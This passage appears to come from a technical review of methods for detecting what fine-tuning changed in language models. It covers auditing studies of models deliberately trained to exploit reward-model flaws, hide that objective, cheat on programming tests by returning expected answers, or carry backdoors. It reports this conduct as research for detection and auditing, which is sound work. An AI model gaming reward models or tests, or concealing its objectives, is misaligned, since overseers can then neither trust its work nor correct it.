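If steering the base model along a direction produces the behaviour, the layers after the intervention must already be able to turn that direction into the behaviour. Steering with the toxic persona latent does this in GPT-4o before the misaligned training. This doesn't show that the base model ever used the direction, since the route from it to the behaviour could have been dormant, as in the two-number example. To show that it did, a researcher would need to find ordinary text on which the direction is active and ablating it changes the base model's output.

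Failing the test doesn't rule a direction out as a cause either. Ward and colleagues computed two vectors for backtracking, and neither induced it in the base model, perhaps because only the fine-tuned model's later layers had learned to respond to them.

Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025), in *Base Models Know How to Reason, Thinking Models Learn When*, tried to induce a set of reasoning behaviours in a base model. They trained SAEs with only 5 to 15 latents on the average activations of sentences in a reasoning model's solutions. Each latent stood for one kind of reasoning step. For each kind, they trained a steering vector that made the base model more likely to produce the reasoning model's next token. They then ran the two models side by side on new problems. Wherever the models predicted different next tokens, the researchers used the SAE to identify the kind of step and added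 the matching vector to the base model's activations.

For four models trained by reinforcement learning, steering the base model closed about 76% of the accuracy gap between the base and reasoning models on mathematics problems. For the five models whose training included SFT on another model's solutions, it closed about 11%. Model size doesn't explain the difference. On grade-school mathematics, steering the same 32-billion-parameter Qwen base model raised accuracy from about 69% to 95.5% with vectors for the reinforcement-learning model, but only to 78.4% with vectors for the SFT model. Both reasoning models scored above 97%.

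Venhoff and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning mainly teaches a model when to use reasoning steps it already has, while SFT on a teacher's solutions adds new ones. The claim about reinforcement learning has better support, because the base model, when steered on only 5% to 12% of tokens, could do most of what the reinforcement-learning models could. But the reasoning model chose every step, and training the vectors could have found mechanisms that the base model does not normally use. The low recovery for SFT may only mean that the researchers failed to find the right vectors, as they acknowledge.

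### Rebuilding the chat model's predictions

Steering usually tests one latent on a few prompts. Minder and colleagues measured how much of chat-tuning a whole set of latents explains. As in the test of difference SAEs, they joined the early layers of the base version of Gemma 2 2B to the later layers of the chat version. They used a set S of crosscoder latents to change the activations passed between them at layer 13. The hybrid activation is

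h_S = x_base + Σⱼ fⱼ (d_chat,j − d_base,j)

where the sum runs over the latents in S. The published formula adds only the chat vectors, which is nearly the same for chat-only latents because their base vectors are so short. For shared latents, it is necessary to subtract the base vector to avoid counting the base model's contribution twice.

They compared the hybrid's next-token predictions with the chat model's own, using KL divergence, in three reference cases:

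- **None** uses the base activation unchanged. Its divergence from the chat model is the gap to close.
- **All** uses every latent, which gives x̂_chat + (x_base − x̂_base). This also swaps the crosscoder's constant bias vectors.
- **Error** uses x̂_base + (x_chat − x̂_chat), so it adds only the part of the change that the dictionary failed to reconstruct.

In the earlier three-dimensional example, the base activation is (10, 0, 0) and the fine-tuned one is (10, 0, 1). If the crosscoder reconstructs them as (10, 0, 0) and (10, 0, 0.6), then All gives (10, 0, 0.6) and Error gives (10, 0, 0.4). Together they contain the whole change, but their effects on the output needn't add up to 100%. If later layers output 450°F whenever the third number exceeds 0.3, All and Error each close the whole gap alone.

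The test used 512 conversations with responses written by the chat model. The researchers measured the divergence over full responses and over tokens 2 to 10, where the two models differ more than three times as much as on average.

| Change to the base activations | Gap closed, full responses | Gap closed, tokens 2 to 10 |
|---|---|---|
| All latents | 59% | 78% |
| Reconstruction error only | Slightly more than 59% | Much less than with all latents |
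| 1,588 latents with the highest norm difference | – | 50% |
| Next 1,588 latents | – | 6% |

The last two rows are for the BatchTopK crosscoder. The first two apply to both crosscoders, which captured almost the same share of the change.

The 78% result shows that the dictionary captures most of what shapes the opening of a response, such as whether the model starts to answer or refuses. Over full responses, it captures at most half. The difference SAE described earlier closed 88% of the gap in a similar test, so at least some of the shortfall comes from the crosscoder rather than from dictionaries in general.

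The contrast between 50% and 6% supports using the norm difference to find latents that matter in a BatchTopK crosscoder. In the L1 crosscoder, the top half did no better than the bottom half, but ranking the latents by Latent Scaling instead made the top half almost as effective as BatchTopK's. Part of the contrast follows from the ranking itself, because swapping a latent's base vector for a chat vector of nearly the same length often changes little. Latents exclusive to one model also tend to fire more often than shared ones, so the top half may have changed the activations more. Adding random directions of the same total size on the same tokens would be a useful control.

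This is the strongest of the four tests, but it doesn't build a chat model from the base model alone. The crosscoder computes the latent activations fⱼ from both models, so when each latent fires depends partly on the chat model. The hybrid also uses the chat model's layers after layer 13. If those layers learned to use an old direction in a new way, the change is already present in the None case and doesn't count as part of the gap. The test also runs the models on finished responses, so it doesn't show whether the hybrid could write a good response itself, where early mistakes would affect the rest.

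#### Changing only the template tokens

Minder and colleagues also tested a much simpler intervention, which used the chat model's full activations on template tokens and the base model's activations everywhere else. This left a KL divergence of 0.239 over full responses and 0.507 on tokens 2 to 10, equal to or slightly better than the results for the best half of the latents, the 1,588 most chat-specific. They left out the first token of each response because the model predicts it directly from the last template token, where this intervention uses the chat model's exact activation.

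The result suggests that much of chat behaviour depends on information the chat model stores at a few formatting positions, which later layers read through attention. It doesn't show what that information is, because the intervention copies whole activations. It may also overstate the importance of these positions. The template tokens are unfamiliar to the base model, so its activations there may disrupt the chat model's later layers. Replacing those activations would repair this disruption as well as add chat behaviour.

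This comparison makes it harder to credit the latents, because copying activations at template tokens needs no dictionary. About 40% of the chat-only latents fire mainly on these tokens, so the two interventions may be doing much the same thing. Applying the latents only to tokens outside the template would show what else they contribute.

### Reconstruction is itself an intervention

Many steering experiments replace the model's activations with a dictionary's edited reconstruction. Even an unedited reconstruction can change behaviour, usually for the worse. *ReSAE* (2026) reports that replacing the activations at four layers of Pythia 1.4B raised the next-token loss from 2.260 to 2.398 with the best dictionaries tested. Those dictionaries explained less of the variance than ordinary SAEs but preserved the model's predictions better, so variance explained is a poor guide to how much harm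 the replacement does.

Reconstruction can also appear to improve a model. Shportko and colleagues studied tool use in a model trained with reinforcement learning instead of SFT. Reconstruction alone, with no latent amplified, raised that model's score from 19% to an average of about 50%. The score rose with all 48 crosscoders, by 7 to 64 percentage points, and the size of the gain was almost unrelated to the crosscoder's training error (a correlation of 0.08). The base model's score also rose, from 0% to 6.8%.

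The researchers suggest that the crosscoder removes noise and keeps the features that matter for tool calls. The scoring method could also explain the result. A response counts as correct if it names any tool listed in the prompt, so anything that makes the model more inclined to call a tool could raise the score, even if the model gets no better at using tools. In one of their examples, the prompt lists seven tools, and the unsteered model asks what the user wants, which scores as a failure. After steering, the model invents a user request to split a list of numbers and calls the tool for splitting lists, which scores as a success.

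A steered model that runs on reconstructed activations should be compared with an unsteered model that does too. If the researchers had compared a steered score of 60% with the original model's 19%, for instance, they would have credited the latent with a gain that came mostly from the reconstruction.

Adding only the decoded change to the original activation avoids this problem. For one latent, the edit is

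h′ = h + (γ − 1) fₖ dₖ

Here γ = 1 changes nothing, γ = 0 ablates latent k, and γ = 2 doubles it. *From Activation to Intervention* (2026) uses this approach in a vision model, and Guo and colleagues also keep the reconstruction error in their interventions. Amplifying a latent this way does nothing on tokens where it is inactive, so to induce a behaviour there, the researcher has to add a fixed multiple of dₖ instead.

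### Controls for steering

A steering result is weak evidence of causation without a comparison to random vectors of the same length. On two of the reinforcement-learning models that Venhoff and colleagues tested, their full method closed about 77% of the accuracy gap, while random vectors of that length widened it by 28% for one model and 13% for the other. When they used the real vectors but chose the kind of reasoning step at random, this still closed 20% to 28% of the gap, so some of the benefit didn't depend on matching the vector to the step.

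Random directions are an easy control to beat, though, because most of them don't correspond to anything the model represents. Vectors for related behaviours are a harder control to beat. Ward and colleagues' controls for their backtracking vector included a vector for deductive steps and another for setting up a problem.

For latents, the closest equivalent is a random sample that fires about as often and as strongly as the chosen ones. *Evaluating Sparse Autoencoders in a Structured Continuous Model* shows how much this comparison can matter, although it studies a small network that forecasts financial volatility. Standard methods had identified five stable groups of concepts in that network, but only one had a clearly larger effect than random latents.

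A control also has to be capable of failing. Shportko and colleagues report that steering the trained model with latents reserved for the base model had no effect. Their crosscoder fixes those latents' decoder vectors for the trained model at zero, so the intervention added nothing. As they point out, this confirms that the code worked, but it doesn't show that the tool-use latent has a different effect from an arbitrary direction. They report no test with random directions.

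Researchers also need to check that the steered text is still coherent, because strong steering can produce the right words in meaningless sentences. Arad and colleagues checked this with perplexity, which is higher when another language model assigns the text a lower probability. They chose the steering strength that gave the best ratio of relevant words to perplexity. Perplexity can miss some failures, because a fluent answer can be wrong and repetitive text is sometimes easy to predict. Reading samples helps catch these.

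Side effects are the last thing to check, because ablating a broad latent can remove the behaviour along with much else. Steering up on unrelated prompts can also reveal that a latent is too broad. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports that steering up its top latent for the cake model made the model discuss baking in answers to unrelated prompts. This confirms that the latent is about baking, but a general baking latent would have the same effect. Tying the latent to the fine-tuning also required the more specific result that steering made the original model accept 450°F.

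## Can an investigator who was not told the behaviour name it?

Causal tests start from a latent that somebody has already picked out, usually knowing what the fine-tuning was meant to do. Someone who only suspects a hidden behaviour has neither the latent nor that knowledge, and a blind test recreates their situation. One group fine-tunes a model to have a particular behaviour. An investigator who is not told the behaviour gets the model and some tools, and writes down what the model seems to have learned to do. The investigator can be a person or an AI agent (a language model that works through a task by calling tools). A grader who knows the behaviour then scores the answer.

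To measure what a tool contributes, researchers compare investigators who have it with those who don't. *Would this change your answer?* (2026) calls the difference the tool's uplift. An investigator who can only chat with the cake model may never ask about baking. A list of latents helps if it prompts a question about ovens, even if no label mentions 450°F, but a perfectly labelled latent adds nothing if the investigator would have asked about baking anyway.

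Blind naming is the fairest test of whether features are useful, because the investigator can't rely on hindsight. A researcher who already knows that the model was fine-tuned to recommend a 450°F oven will spot an oven latent in a long list, but a blind investigator has to pick it out from latents for punctuation and politeness. The test doesn't measure reconstruction or control, and the score also depends on the investigator's skill, the number of guesses and the strictness of the grader. Because the behaviour has to be planted, it is unclear how far the results apply to behaviours that arise by themselves.

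### Anthropic's auditing game

In the best-known blind test with human investigators, from March 2025, Marks, Treutlein and colleagues gave four teams a modified version of Claude 3.5 Haiku and asked them what was wrong with it (*Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*).

The planted objective involved reward models, which developers train to score answers as human raters would and then use in reinforcement learning. The researchers invented 52 flaws in reward models, such as scoring recipes higher if they contain chocolate, even where it doesn't belong. They trained Claude on synthetic documents that presented the flaws as real, then used SFT and reinforcement learning to make it exploit 47 of them. The model also exploited the other five, as well as new flaws described in its prompt, and the researchers concluded that it had acquired a general objective of getting high scores from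 reward models. They also trained it not to admit this objective.

To succeed, a team had to list more than 90% of the reward-model flaws and identify them as the source of one odd habit, ending poems with a verse about the poem itself. The decisive step was finding the synthetic documents, which made up one in 10,000 of the pretraining texts that three of the teams received. A team that found them could then get the full list of flaws by searching the data or asking the model.

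| Team | Access | How it found the documents | Researcher-hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Weights, training data, SAEs | A latent for reward-model flaws | 1.5 |
| 2 | Weights, training data, SAEs | SAEs and prefilling | 31 |
| 3 | Weights and training data, no SAEs | Prefilling and keyword searches | 10 |
| 4 | Chat access only | Never found them | More than 70 |

A single researcher was responsible for Team 1's success. The researcher gave the model the sentence "The assistant is an AI model that exhibits potentially concerning behaviors", read through the latents active on the final full stop, and after nearly 200 found one that activated most strongly on the synthetic documents. Team 2 began by chatting with the model and noting its odd behaviours. It then found a latent that fired when the model abruptly changed the subject, for example to recommend a film, and examined latents with similar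 decoder vectors. Later it wrote a prompt listing the odd behaviours it had found, and the eighth most active latent on that prompt was one for reward-model flaws.

Team 3 relied on prefilling, writing the start of the model's answer and letting the model continue. When the team started the answer with a hidden note about what "not to mention", the model sometimes went on to mention reward models. The team was about to search the data for that term when it found the documents by searching for a recurring fictional name.

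Team 4, which had neither the weights nor the training data, identified fewer than 15% of the flaws. Its failure alone doesn't show which of the two it needed. But Team 3 succeeded without using the weights, which suggests that Team 4 failed because it lacked the data.

#### What the SAEs contributed

The 90-minute win is weaker evidence for SAEs than it seems, because Marks and colleagues later found that a much simpler tool, semantic search, could have done the same. Semantic search uses a small language model to rank documents by how close they are in meaning to a query. When the query was Team 1's sentence, one of the synthetic documents ranked 20th. The search doesn't use the model under investigation, so it can't extract hidden knowledge from it. The latent might also have only matched one text about badly behaved AI with another.

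The SAEs did better than searching the training data for similar text when the starting text had nothing to do with AI. Anthropic's *Auditing language models for hidden objectives* (2025), a summary for general readers, gives an example in which the model adds chocolate to an omelette recipe. Searching for similar text finds only more recipes, but the latents active while the model writes the recipe include some for reward-model flaws.

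Marks and colleagues also examined the marker that opens the assistant's turn. Across 100 ordinary chat prompts, 83 of the SAE's million latents were active on this marker more than 90% of the time, and two of the 83 related to reward-model flaws. An auditor could easily read 83 descriptions. But the researchers thought of this search only after noticing that one of the latents was often active there, so the search wasn't blind.

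The causal evidence is less clear. According to Anthropic's summary, switching the latents on and off shows that they are responsible for the chocolate behaviour. But the full paper reports that for some flaws, amplifying a relevant latent made the behaviour less likely, for reasons the researchers did not understand. The latents stood out only when the researchers steered strongly and ranked the effects by size, ignoring direction.

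The game also provides little evidence about model diffing, because the SAEs described only the modified model. The SAEs' training data included the synthetic documents, which the teams also read to work out what the latents meant. An outside auditor would usually have neither advantage. Marks and colleagues briefly tried stage-wise diffing and found it ineffective, but they did not study it closely enough to be confident.

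### AuditBench

Human teams can play a game like this only once, because afterwards they know the answer. *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with an agent that can start afresh every time. The researchers used LoRA to plant 14 behaviours in Llama 3.3 70B. For example, one model defers to users who are wrong, and another criticises proposals to regulate AI.

They made four models for each behaviour, 56 in all, by combining two ways of planting the behaviour with two ways of hiding it. They planted it by training the model either on conversations that demonstrate the behaviour or on synthetic documents that describe it. They hid it by training the model on answers that don't admit to it, and for half of the models they used KTO, a method that also penalises confessions.

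The investigator was Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It could always chat with the target and set the target's system prompt, and in most conditions it had one extra tool. After writing 25,000 tokens, it made ten guesses, and a run counted as a success if any guess identified the behaviour. Each tool's score covers 896 runs, 16 for each target model.

| Extra tool | Successful runs |
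|---|---|
| None | 35.5% |
| Text completion outside the chat format, with generated prompts | 58.0% |
| Having the model write the user's messages, with generated prompts | 53.2% |
| Prefilling, with generated prompts | 51.6% |
| The same three tools without generated prompts | 34.5% to 35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated auditing program | 30.9% |
| Steering towards honesty | 22.3% |

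The three best tools use only the target model's text. In each, a second language model writes varied inputs, and the agent reads the target's responses. The same techniques gave no benefit without the second model's inputs.

SAEs helped little on any kind of target. Other tools that use the model's internals helped somewhat more, especially activation oracles, which are language models trained to answer questions about activations. But they helped mostly on models trained on documents and without KTO. On the KTO models, the agent did slightly worse with tools that use internals than with ordinary chat. *The Model Organism Lottery* (2026) likewise reports that the training method strongly affects how easily researchers can interpret a planted behaviour.

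AuditBench's SAE tool ran 50 general prompts through the target model, encoded the activations at one layer with a public SAE for the original Llama model, and listed the 50 most active latents at each token, after a language model had filtered out incoherent lists. The agent never saw the same list for the original Llama, so it could not tell which latents fine-tuning had changed. A list of differences might have been much shorter and more useful. AuditBench is therefore good evidence against giving an agent a raw list of active latents, but not against model-diffing tools such as crosscoders or difference SAEs.

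Even this simple list sometimes helped. For one version of the model that opposes AI regulation, the agent found the behaviour in 1 of 16 runs with ordinary chat alone and in 8 when it also had the SAE. The listed latents concerned AI governance and criticism of government, which led the agent to ask about particular policies. On the same model, though, the agent succeeded in 14 of 16 runs with activation oracles and in 15 with each of two text-based tools.

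#### From evidence to an answer

Sheshadri and colleagues also tested the tools without an agent, by asking a language model whether each tool's output contained enough information to identify the behaviour. Tools that did well on this test often failed to help the agent. The researchers call this the tool-to-agent gap and describe three causes.

One problem is that agents don't always use the tools they have. When offered text completion without generated prompts, the agent never called it in two-thirds of runs. Another problem is that agents get distracted. Agents that read the Petri summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents without them, and half of the agents with summaries used their questions to pursue ideas from the summaries, such as self-preservation, that were unrelated to the planted behaviour.

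The third cause matters most for features. One model cheats on impossible programming problems by writing code that returns the expected test answers. Its SAE list included a latent for the input and output formats of competitive programming problems, which is close to the right subject. Agents asked general questions about puzzles and coding, and missed the cheating. A judge who knows the answer can easily see why the latent is relevant, but an investigator has to think of the right hypothesis first. The same hindsight affects any study in which researchers decide that a latent's examples fit a behaviour they already know about.

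Sheshadri and colleagues acknowledge that a stronger agent might close part of the gap. Barez and colleagues still list developing interpretability tools that give agents exceptional gains as an open challenge.

An investigator can fail because the model rarely shows the behaviour it was trained to have. *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning* (2026) screened 13 of the smaller AuditBench models, built on Qwen3-14B. To pass, a model had to show its behaviour on more than half of the prompts meant to trigger it, and clearly more often than the original Qwen did. Only seven passed. The scores in the table come from the Llama models, which all showed their behaviour more than the original model did, but a benchmark needs this check before anyone can blame a tool for missing a behaviour.

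### The activation difference lens

The auditing game and AuditBench gave investigators a fine-tuned model without a comparison to its base. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* does make the comparison, and needs no dictionary for it. Its activation difference lens works as follows:

1. Run both models on 10,000 pretraining texts that have nothing to do with the fine-tuning, and record the middle-layer activations on the first five tokens.
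2. Average the activation differences separately at each of the five positions, which gives five vectors.
3. Decode each vector into tokens. The logit lens does this by treating the vector as if it came from the last layer and converting it straight into scores for the next token. Patchscope inserts the vector into a prompt in which the model has been repeating words, and records which token the model then predicts.
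4. Steer the fine-tuned model with each vector while it answers 20 ordinary requests, such as one for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist. A search finds the greatest strength at which the answers stay coherent.

Averaging makes the trace readable. Suppose the difference on text i is δᵢ = c + rᵢ, where c is a shift that fine-tuning adds on every text and rᵢ depends on the text. If the rᵢ are independent and have an expected value of zero, the typical length of their average over N texts shrinks in proportion to 1/√N. With 10,000 texts, the average is about a hundredth as long as a typical rᵢ. Even if each rᵢ is ten times as long as c, their average is only about a tenth as long as c.

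The lens therefore picks up constant shifts, which a difference SAE and Chopra's procedure can both miss.

For most of the 33 narrow model organisms, the decoded tokens were easy to interpret. Patchscope gave "stocks" and "investments" for a model trained on risky financial advice, and "cat" and "kitty" for one that had acquired a preference for cats from number sequences. Between 20% and 80% of the top 20 tokens at the best position were relevant to the fine-tuning, depending on the type of organism and the model.

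The blind test used GPT-5 as the investigator. One version received the decoded tokens and the steered answers, and the other received only ordinary answers to the same 20 requests. Both could then send a limited number of prompts to the two models. A second language model graded the investigators' descriptions from 1 to 5. For false facts, a grade of 2 required the right subject, and higher grades required specific facts.

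| Investigator | Prompts allowed | Grade 2 or higher | Grade 4 or higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| With the lens | 0 | 82% | 24% |
| With the lens | 5 | 91% | 30% |
| Chat only | 50 | 39% | 1% |

The agent with the lens was more than twice as likely as the chat-only agent to identify the broad aim and about 30 times as likely to identify the details, using a tenth as many prompts. The second ratio is very imprecise because the chat-only agent identified the details in only 1% of its 165 runs (five on each of 33 models), which is one or two runs. One more success could have changed the ratio a great deal.

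The gap between the 91% and the 30% shows that, for most of the models, the agent learned roughly what the training was about but not much of what it taught. For the baking model built on Gemma 3 1B, for example, the agent reported training in technical culinary instruction, with recipe language and "thermal techniques", and got a 3. An equivalent answer for the invented cake model would be close to "something about baking".

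The lens also showed little or no trace of broad chat-tuning. When the researchers mixed an equal amount of ordinary text into the training data of the false-fact models, the agents' average grade no longer rose above 2. Part of the lens's success therefore comes from how easy narrowly fine-tuned models are to read.

The logit lens decodes a direction from the middle of the network as if it already had the meaning it will have at the end, but later layers may transform it. *Reading Fine-Tuning Diffs Through Lenses* (2026), a study of backdoor detection, estimates that transformation with a matrix J for each layer of the base model. It then decodes Jδ̄, the approximate effect of the average difference δ̄ on the final layer, instead of δ̄ itself.

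Among the dictionary methods, *Delta-Crosscoder* reports grades comparable to those of the lens. It uses a fixed set of latents, examples and steered answers, without an agent that questions the models.

### Diff Mining

Kocher, West and colleagues (2026), in *Diff Mining*, leave out the activations altogether and compare only the two models' outputs. Before a language model assigns probabilities, it gives every token v in its vocabulary a score called a logit. For a text x, the method computes

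Δᵛ(x) = logit_ft(v | x) − logit_base(v | x)

At each of the first 30 positions in 1,000 web texts, the method keeps the 100 tokens whose logits rose most. It then counts how often each token was kept, and the investigator sees the tokens with the highest counts.

Ranking tokens by the difference in their log-probabilities between the two models would give the same order as ranking them by the difference in their logits. A token's log-probability is its logit minus a constant shared by every token at that position, so using log-probabilities shifts all the differences equally. An auditor who can get complete next-token probabilities from both models therefore doesn't need their weights to compute this ranking.

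If the 100 tokens listed at each position were chosen at random from a vocabulary of 150,000, each token would be listed at about 0.07% of positions. For a model trained on false baking facts, "Technique" was listed at 20% of positions and "Frozen" at nearly 10%. One of the false facts was that bakers should use frozen butter.

Kocher and colleagues compared their method, Diff Mining, with the activation difference lens on versions of a baking model whose training data contained increasing amounts of ordinary text. Diff Mining found more relevant tokens at every ratio, and an agent given its tokens got higher grades. But the comparison covers only one family of model organisms, based on Qwen3 1.7B, and uses the logit-lens version of the activation difference lens. The original study of the activation difference lens found Patchscope more effective than the logit lens, so Diff Mining may have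 a smaller lead over the full method.

They also applied it to an open copy of the auditing-game model, built on Llama 3.3 70B. A single pass over web text found tokens related to at least a third of the 52 flaws, including "chocolate", "atomic" and the programming language "Kotlin". "AI" was on the list at about 60% of positions, which points to the theme that connects the flaws.

These tokens would give an auditor a good start, but they don't fully specify the behaviours. For example, the model adds an element's atomic number in brackets whenever it mentions the element, and nobody could deduce that from "aluminum" and "atomic" alone. The researchers matched the tokens to the flaws with the full list in front of them, which is much easier than doing it blind. The tokens for some flaws also appeared only with the right texts. Colour words appeared on multilingual text, for example, because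 one flaw concerns colours in Spanish answers.

A simple count also mixes everything that fine-tuning taught into one list. To separate the parts, Kocher and colleagues arrange the positive logit differences in a matrix M, with one row per text position and one column per token, and approximate it as

M ≈ WH

where all the entries of W and H are zero or positive. Each row of H is a topic, a set of tokens that tend to rise together, and W gives the strength of each topic at each position. On a model trained on false facts about both baking and code comments, one topic contained baking words and another mostly coding words. A third contained fragments of words in capital letters, which came from the headings of the synthetic documents.

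This is close to what a dictionary does, on a much smaller scale. W corresponds to the latent activations and H to the decoder vectors. Unlike a decoder vector, a topic consists of output tokens, so a researcher can't add it to the model's activations or remove it to test what it does.

### Describing the answers

An even simpler approach is to read what the two models write. *Simple LLM Baselines Are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf, Schrodi and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of doing this. Both turn the two models' answers to 1,000 real user prompts into a list of statements such as "the fine-tuned model gives shorter answers".

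In the first method, a language model lists the differences between each pair of answers, a clustering algorithm groups similar differences, and the language model summarises each group. The second method gives both models' answers to a separate reader model, Llama 3.3 70B, and encodes the reader's activations with an SAE. It then finds latents that fire more often on one model's answers than on the other's, and a language model turns them into statements. These latents describe the text of the answers and contain no information about the fine-tuned model's own activations, so a good result for the first method doesn't count against dictionaries trained on the models themselves.

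To test the statements, a language-model judge looked at answers to 500 new prompts. For a statement h,

frequency(h) = (pairs of answers to which h applies) / (all pairs)

accuracy(h) = (pairs in which h picks the right model) / (pairs to which h applies)

The two methods had similar frequency and accuracy. They differed mainly in the level at which they described changes. When a new version of Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite began using more tables, the language model identified the change as more tables, while the SAE method identified it as more vertical bars and hyphens.

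Both methods detected that a Qwen model trained on risky financial tips gave harmful advice. The statement describing this behaviour was 100% accurate but applied to only 17 of 500 prompts (3.4%), which shows that a serious behaviour can nearly be missed. Only the language model detected that the average answer had shrunk from 496 tokens to 68.

Neither method found the behaviour planted in a Gemma model, an unstated assumption that the user is a woman. The assumption hardly ever affected the answers to these prompts, so no description of the answers could have revealed it. Kempf and colleagues think access to the model's internals might have. Feature methods have their best chance of helping in this case, but Kempf and colleagues did not try one.

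Another approach is to have the fine-tuned model describe its own changes. Goel, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Interpret Weight Differences in Language Models*, fine-tuned many models with known changes and used them to train an adapter. When the adapter is added to a new fine-tuned model of the same kind, that model describes in words how it has changed. In two proof-of-concept settings, models with the adapter accurately reported hidden behaviours and summarised new knowledge. This gives the investigator a direct description of the change instead of a list of tokens or latents to interpret, but the investigator still needs some other way to check it.

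### Predicting side effects from a crosscoder

Kassem, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *Reviving Your MNEME*, used a crosscoder for a related problem, finding the unintended effects of fine-tuning without access to the fine-tuning data. Their method, MNEME, has four steps:

1. Train a BatchTopK crosscoder on layer 14 of both models, using about 200 million tokens of general text or conversation.
2. Find the latents that fine-tuning strengthened or weakened, using Latent Scaling or the decoder norms.
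3. Have a language model describe each of these latents from its strongest examples.
4. Sort the descriptions into broad categories such as chemistry, law or religion.

One test of MNEME used models trained to forget dangerous knowledge of biology. This training can also damage knowledge of related subjects, so the researchers checked whether MNEME's categories matched the subjects in which the models' exam scores had fallen. MNEME identified 92% to 96% of those subjects in two Llama models. For a third model, Zephyr 7B, the paper reports 98% in the text and 88% in a chart. Random guessing identified 47%, and GPT-4o, when asked which subjects seemed related to the training, identified 41% to 47%.

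The paper calls this measure accuracy, but its formula is

(damaged subjects that the method predicted) / (all damaged subjects)

which is normally called recall. A method that predicted damage to every subject would score 100%. High recall is useful only with a low rate of false alarms, and the formula takes no account of those.

On chat models, the researchers looked for latents related to harmful behaviour. MNEME scored 68% on a model with emergent misalignment and 82% on a model trained for absolute obedience, compared with 28% and 37% for GPT-4o's guesses. After harmless instruction-tuning, which can also weaken a model's refusals, GPT-4o's guesses scored 94% and MNEME scored 93%. GPT-4o was given the subject of the fine-tuning and MNEME was not, so a near-tie is a fairly good result for the crosscoder, but it also shows that an informed guess alone can score highly.

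MNEME's output is much less specific than an answer in the auditing game. A developer can use "chemistry" to choose which exam to run again, but the word doesn't name a behaviour. Kassem and colleagues also describe their evidence as correlational, since they did not steer or ablate the latents to test whether those latents cause the side effects.

### When a dictionary is worth the trouble

Nothing so far justifies training a dictionary just to find out what a narrow fine-tune was about. Averaging activations over 10,000 short texts or counting logits over 1,000 takes very little computation, while MNEME's crosscoders each needed about 200 million tokens. The simple methods usually find the subject, and the one dictionary method compared directly with the activation difference lens did about as well.

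The case for a dictionary is stronger when fine-tuning changes several things or changes them only in certain contexts. An average can't separate two shifts that always occur together, and it can obscure a shift that varies between texts. If fine-tuning adds a vector v on half of all texts and −v on the other half, the average is zero. If it adds v on one text in 1,000, as a backdoor might, the average is v/1,000. A difference SAE could represent either change with latents that fire only where the change occurs, if its training text includes enough examples. Diff Mining's topics can also separate changes, but only if they affect the next-token scores on the chosen texts.

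Latents are also reusable. Once researchers have found the toxic persona latent, they can check it in every later fine-tune of the same model by running some prompts. With the activation difference lens, they start again each time with an unlabelled vector. This advantage mainly applies to base dictionaries, because researchers normally have to train a crosscoder again for each new pair of models.

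The third advantage is that a researcher can edit one latent and leave the others alone. Steering with the raw average difference tests everything in the vector at once. If the cake model also became more confident, removing the average would remove some of its confidence along with the bad temperature. A dictionary may have a separate latent for each. This helps mostly after the first clue, when an investigator has a hypothesis and needs to know whether that part of the change produces the behaviour.

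These advantages haven't yet produced a clear win in a blind test. The SAE succeeded in the auditing game, but a simpler method could have taken its place, and the AuditBench agent had no information about what had changed. A more direct experiment would give the same agent the AuditBench models together with the original Llama, and compare a crosscoder or difference SAE with the activation difference lens, Diff Mining and generated prompts. It should include behaviours that appear only in rare contexts, because an average is most likely to miss those.

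## What would show that a feature is specific to the fine-tuning?

A latent can help an investigator find the right answer and still have little to do with the behaviour that fine-tuning taught. Suppose a crosscoder trained on the base model and the cake model produces a latent that fires on cake questions and whose decoder vector for the base model is close to zero. The latent might represent the false temperature. But fine-tuning also exposed the cake model to thousands of baking questions, so the same latent might have appeared even if every answer had correctly recommended 350°F.

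At least five rival explanations could account for such a latent, and each needs its own control:

| Rival explanation | How it could produce the latent | Control |
|---|---|---|
| The training prompts | The cake model has read many baking questions, whatever the answers were | A model fine-tuned on the same questions with 350°F answers |
| Any fine-tuning at all | Further training of any kind shifts the activations | Models fine-tuned on unrelated tasks, each compared with its own base |
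| The chat format | Only one of the two models has learned the chat template | Two chat models, or the same conversations given to the base model as plain text |
| An accident of dictionary training | The sparsity penalty or the random starting values make a shared concept look exclusive | A dictionary trained on two identical models, and repeated training with other seeds |
| A narrow test model | Every training document is about baking, so the model represents baking everywhere | The same fine-tuning with ordinary text mixed in |

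Most of these controls test only one explanation. If the latent appears in crosscoders trained from several seeds, it probably isn't an accident of dictionary training, but it could still come from the baking questions.

The chat format is the easiest of the five to deal with here. The cake model was fine-tuned from a chat model, so comparing it with that chat model, instead of the pretrained model both came from, removes most of the difference in format. Researchers studying chat-tuning itself can't do this, so they need the plain-text comparison.

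### Accidents of dictionary training

*Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026), a review, warns that an apparent difference between models can come partly from how the dictionary was trained. L1 crosscoders, for example, can make a feature look exclusive to one model when both models have it. Barez and colleagues recommend treating apparently exclusive features as hypotheses, since fine-tuning may only have rotated the direction of an existing feature.

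The most basic check is to compare a model with itself. *Delta-Crosscoder* reports this test on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. For each latent, the researchers computed the relative norm

‖d_base‖ / (‖d_base‖ + ‖d_ft‖)

which is 0.5 when the two decoder vectors are equally long. The values for the non-shared latents stayed between 0.492 and 0.506, so the longer vector was never more than about 3% longer than the shorter one. No latent passed the steering test or had strongest examples that suggested a real difference.

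This is reassuring for a method designed to look for small differences, but the test is easy to pass. Identical models have identical activations, so the activation difference is zero on every token. Both decoders have the same target, and the delta loss reduces to

‖(D_ft − D_base) f_Δ‖²

which pushes the two decoder vectors of every active non-shared latent together. The test can catch a fault in the training procedure. It can't show whether the method would turn a harmless change into an impressive-looking latent. For that, researchers could compare a model with a copy given some extra training on ordinary text, so that the activations differ but there is no planted behaviour to find.

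In causal tests, removing random latents serves as a similar control. Batra and colleagues found that accuracy on spatial questions fell by 12.3 points when they removed the spatial latents they had selected, but by only 0.5 points when they removed random latents from the same layers.

### Effects of any fine-tuning

Two studies of fine-tuned behaviour show how to rule out effects that any further training would have. Both measure outputs rather than features, but researchers could apply the same designs to features.

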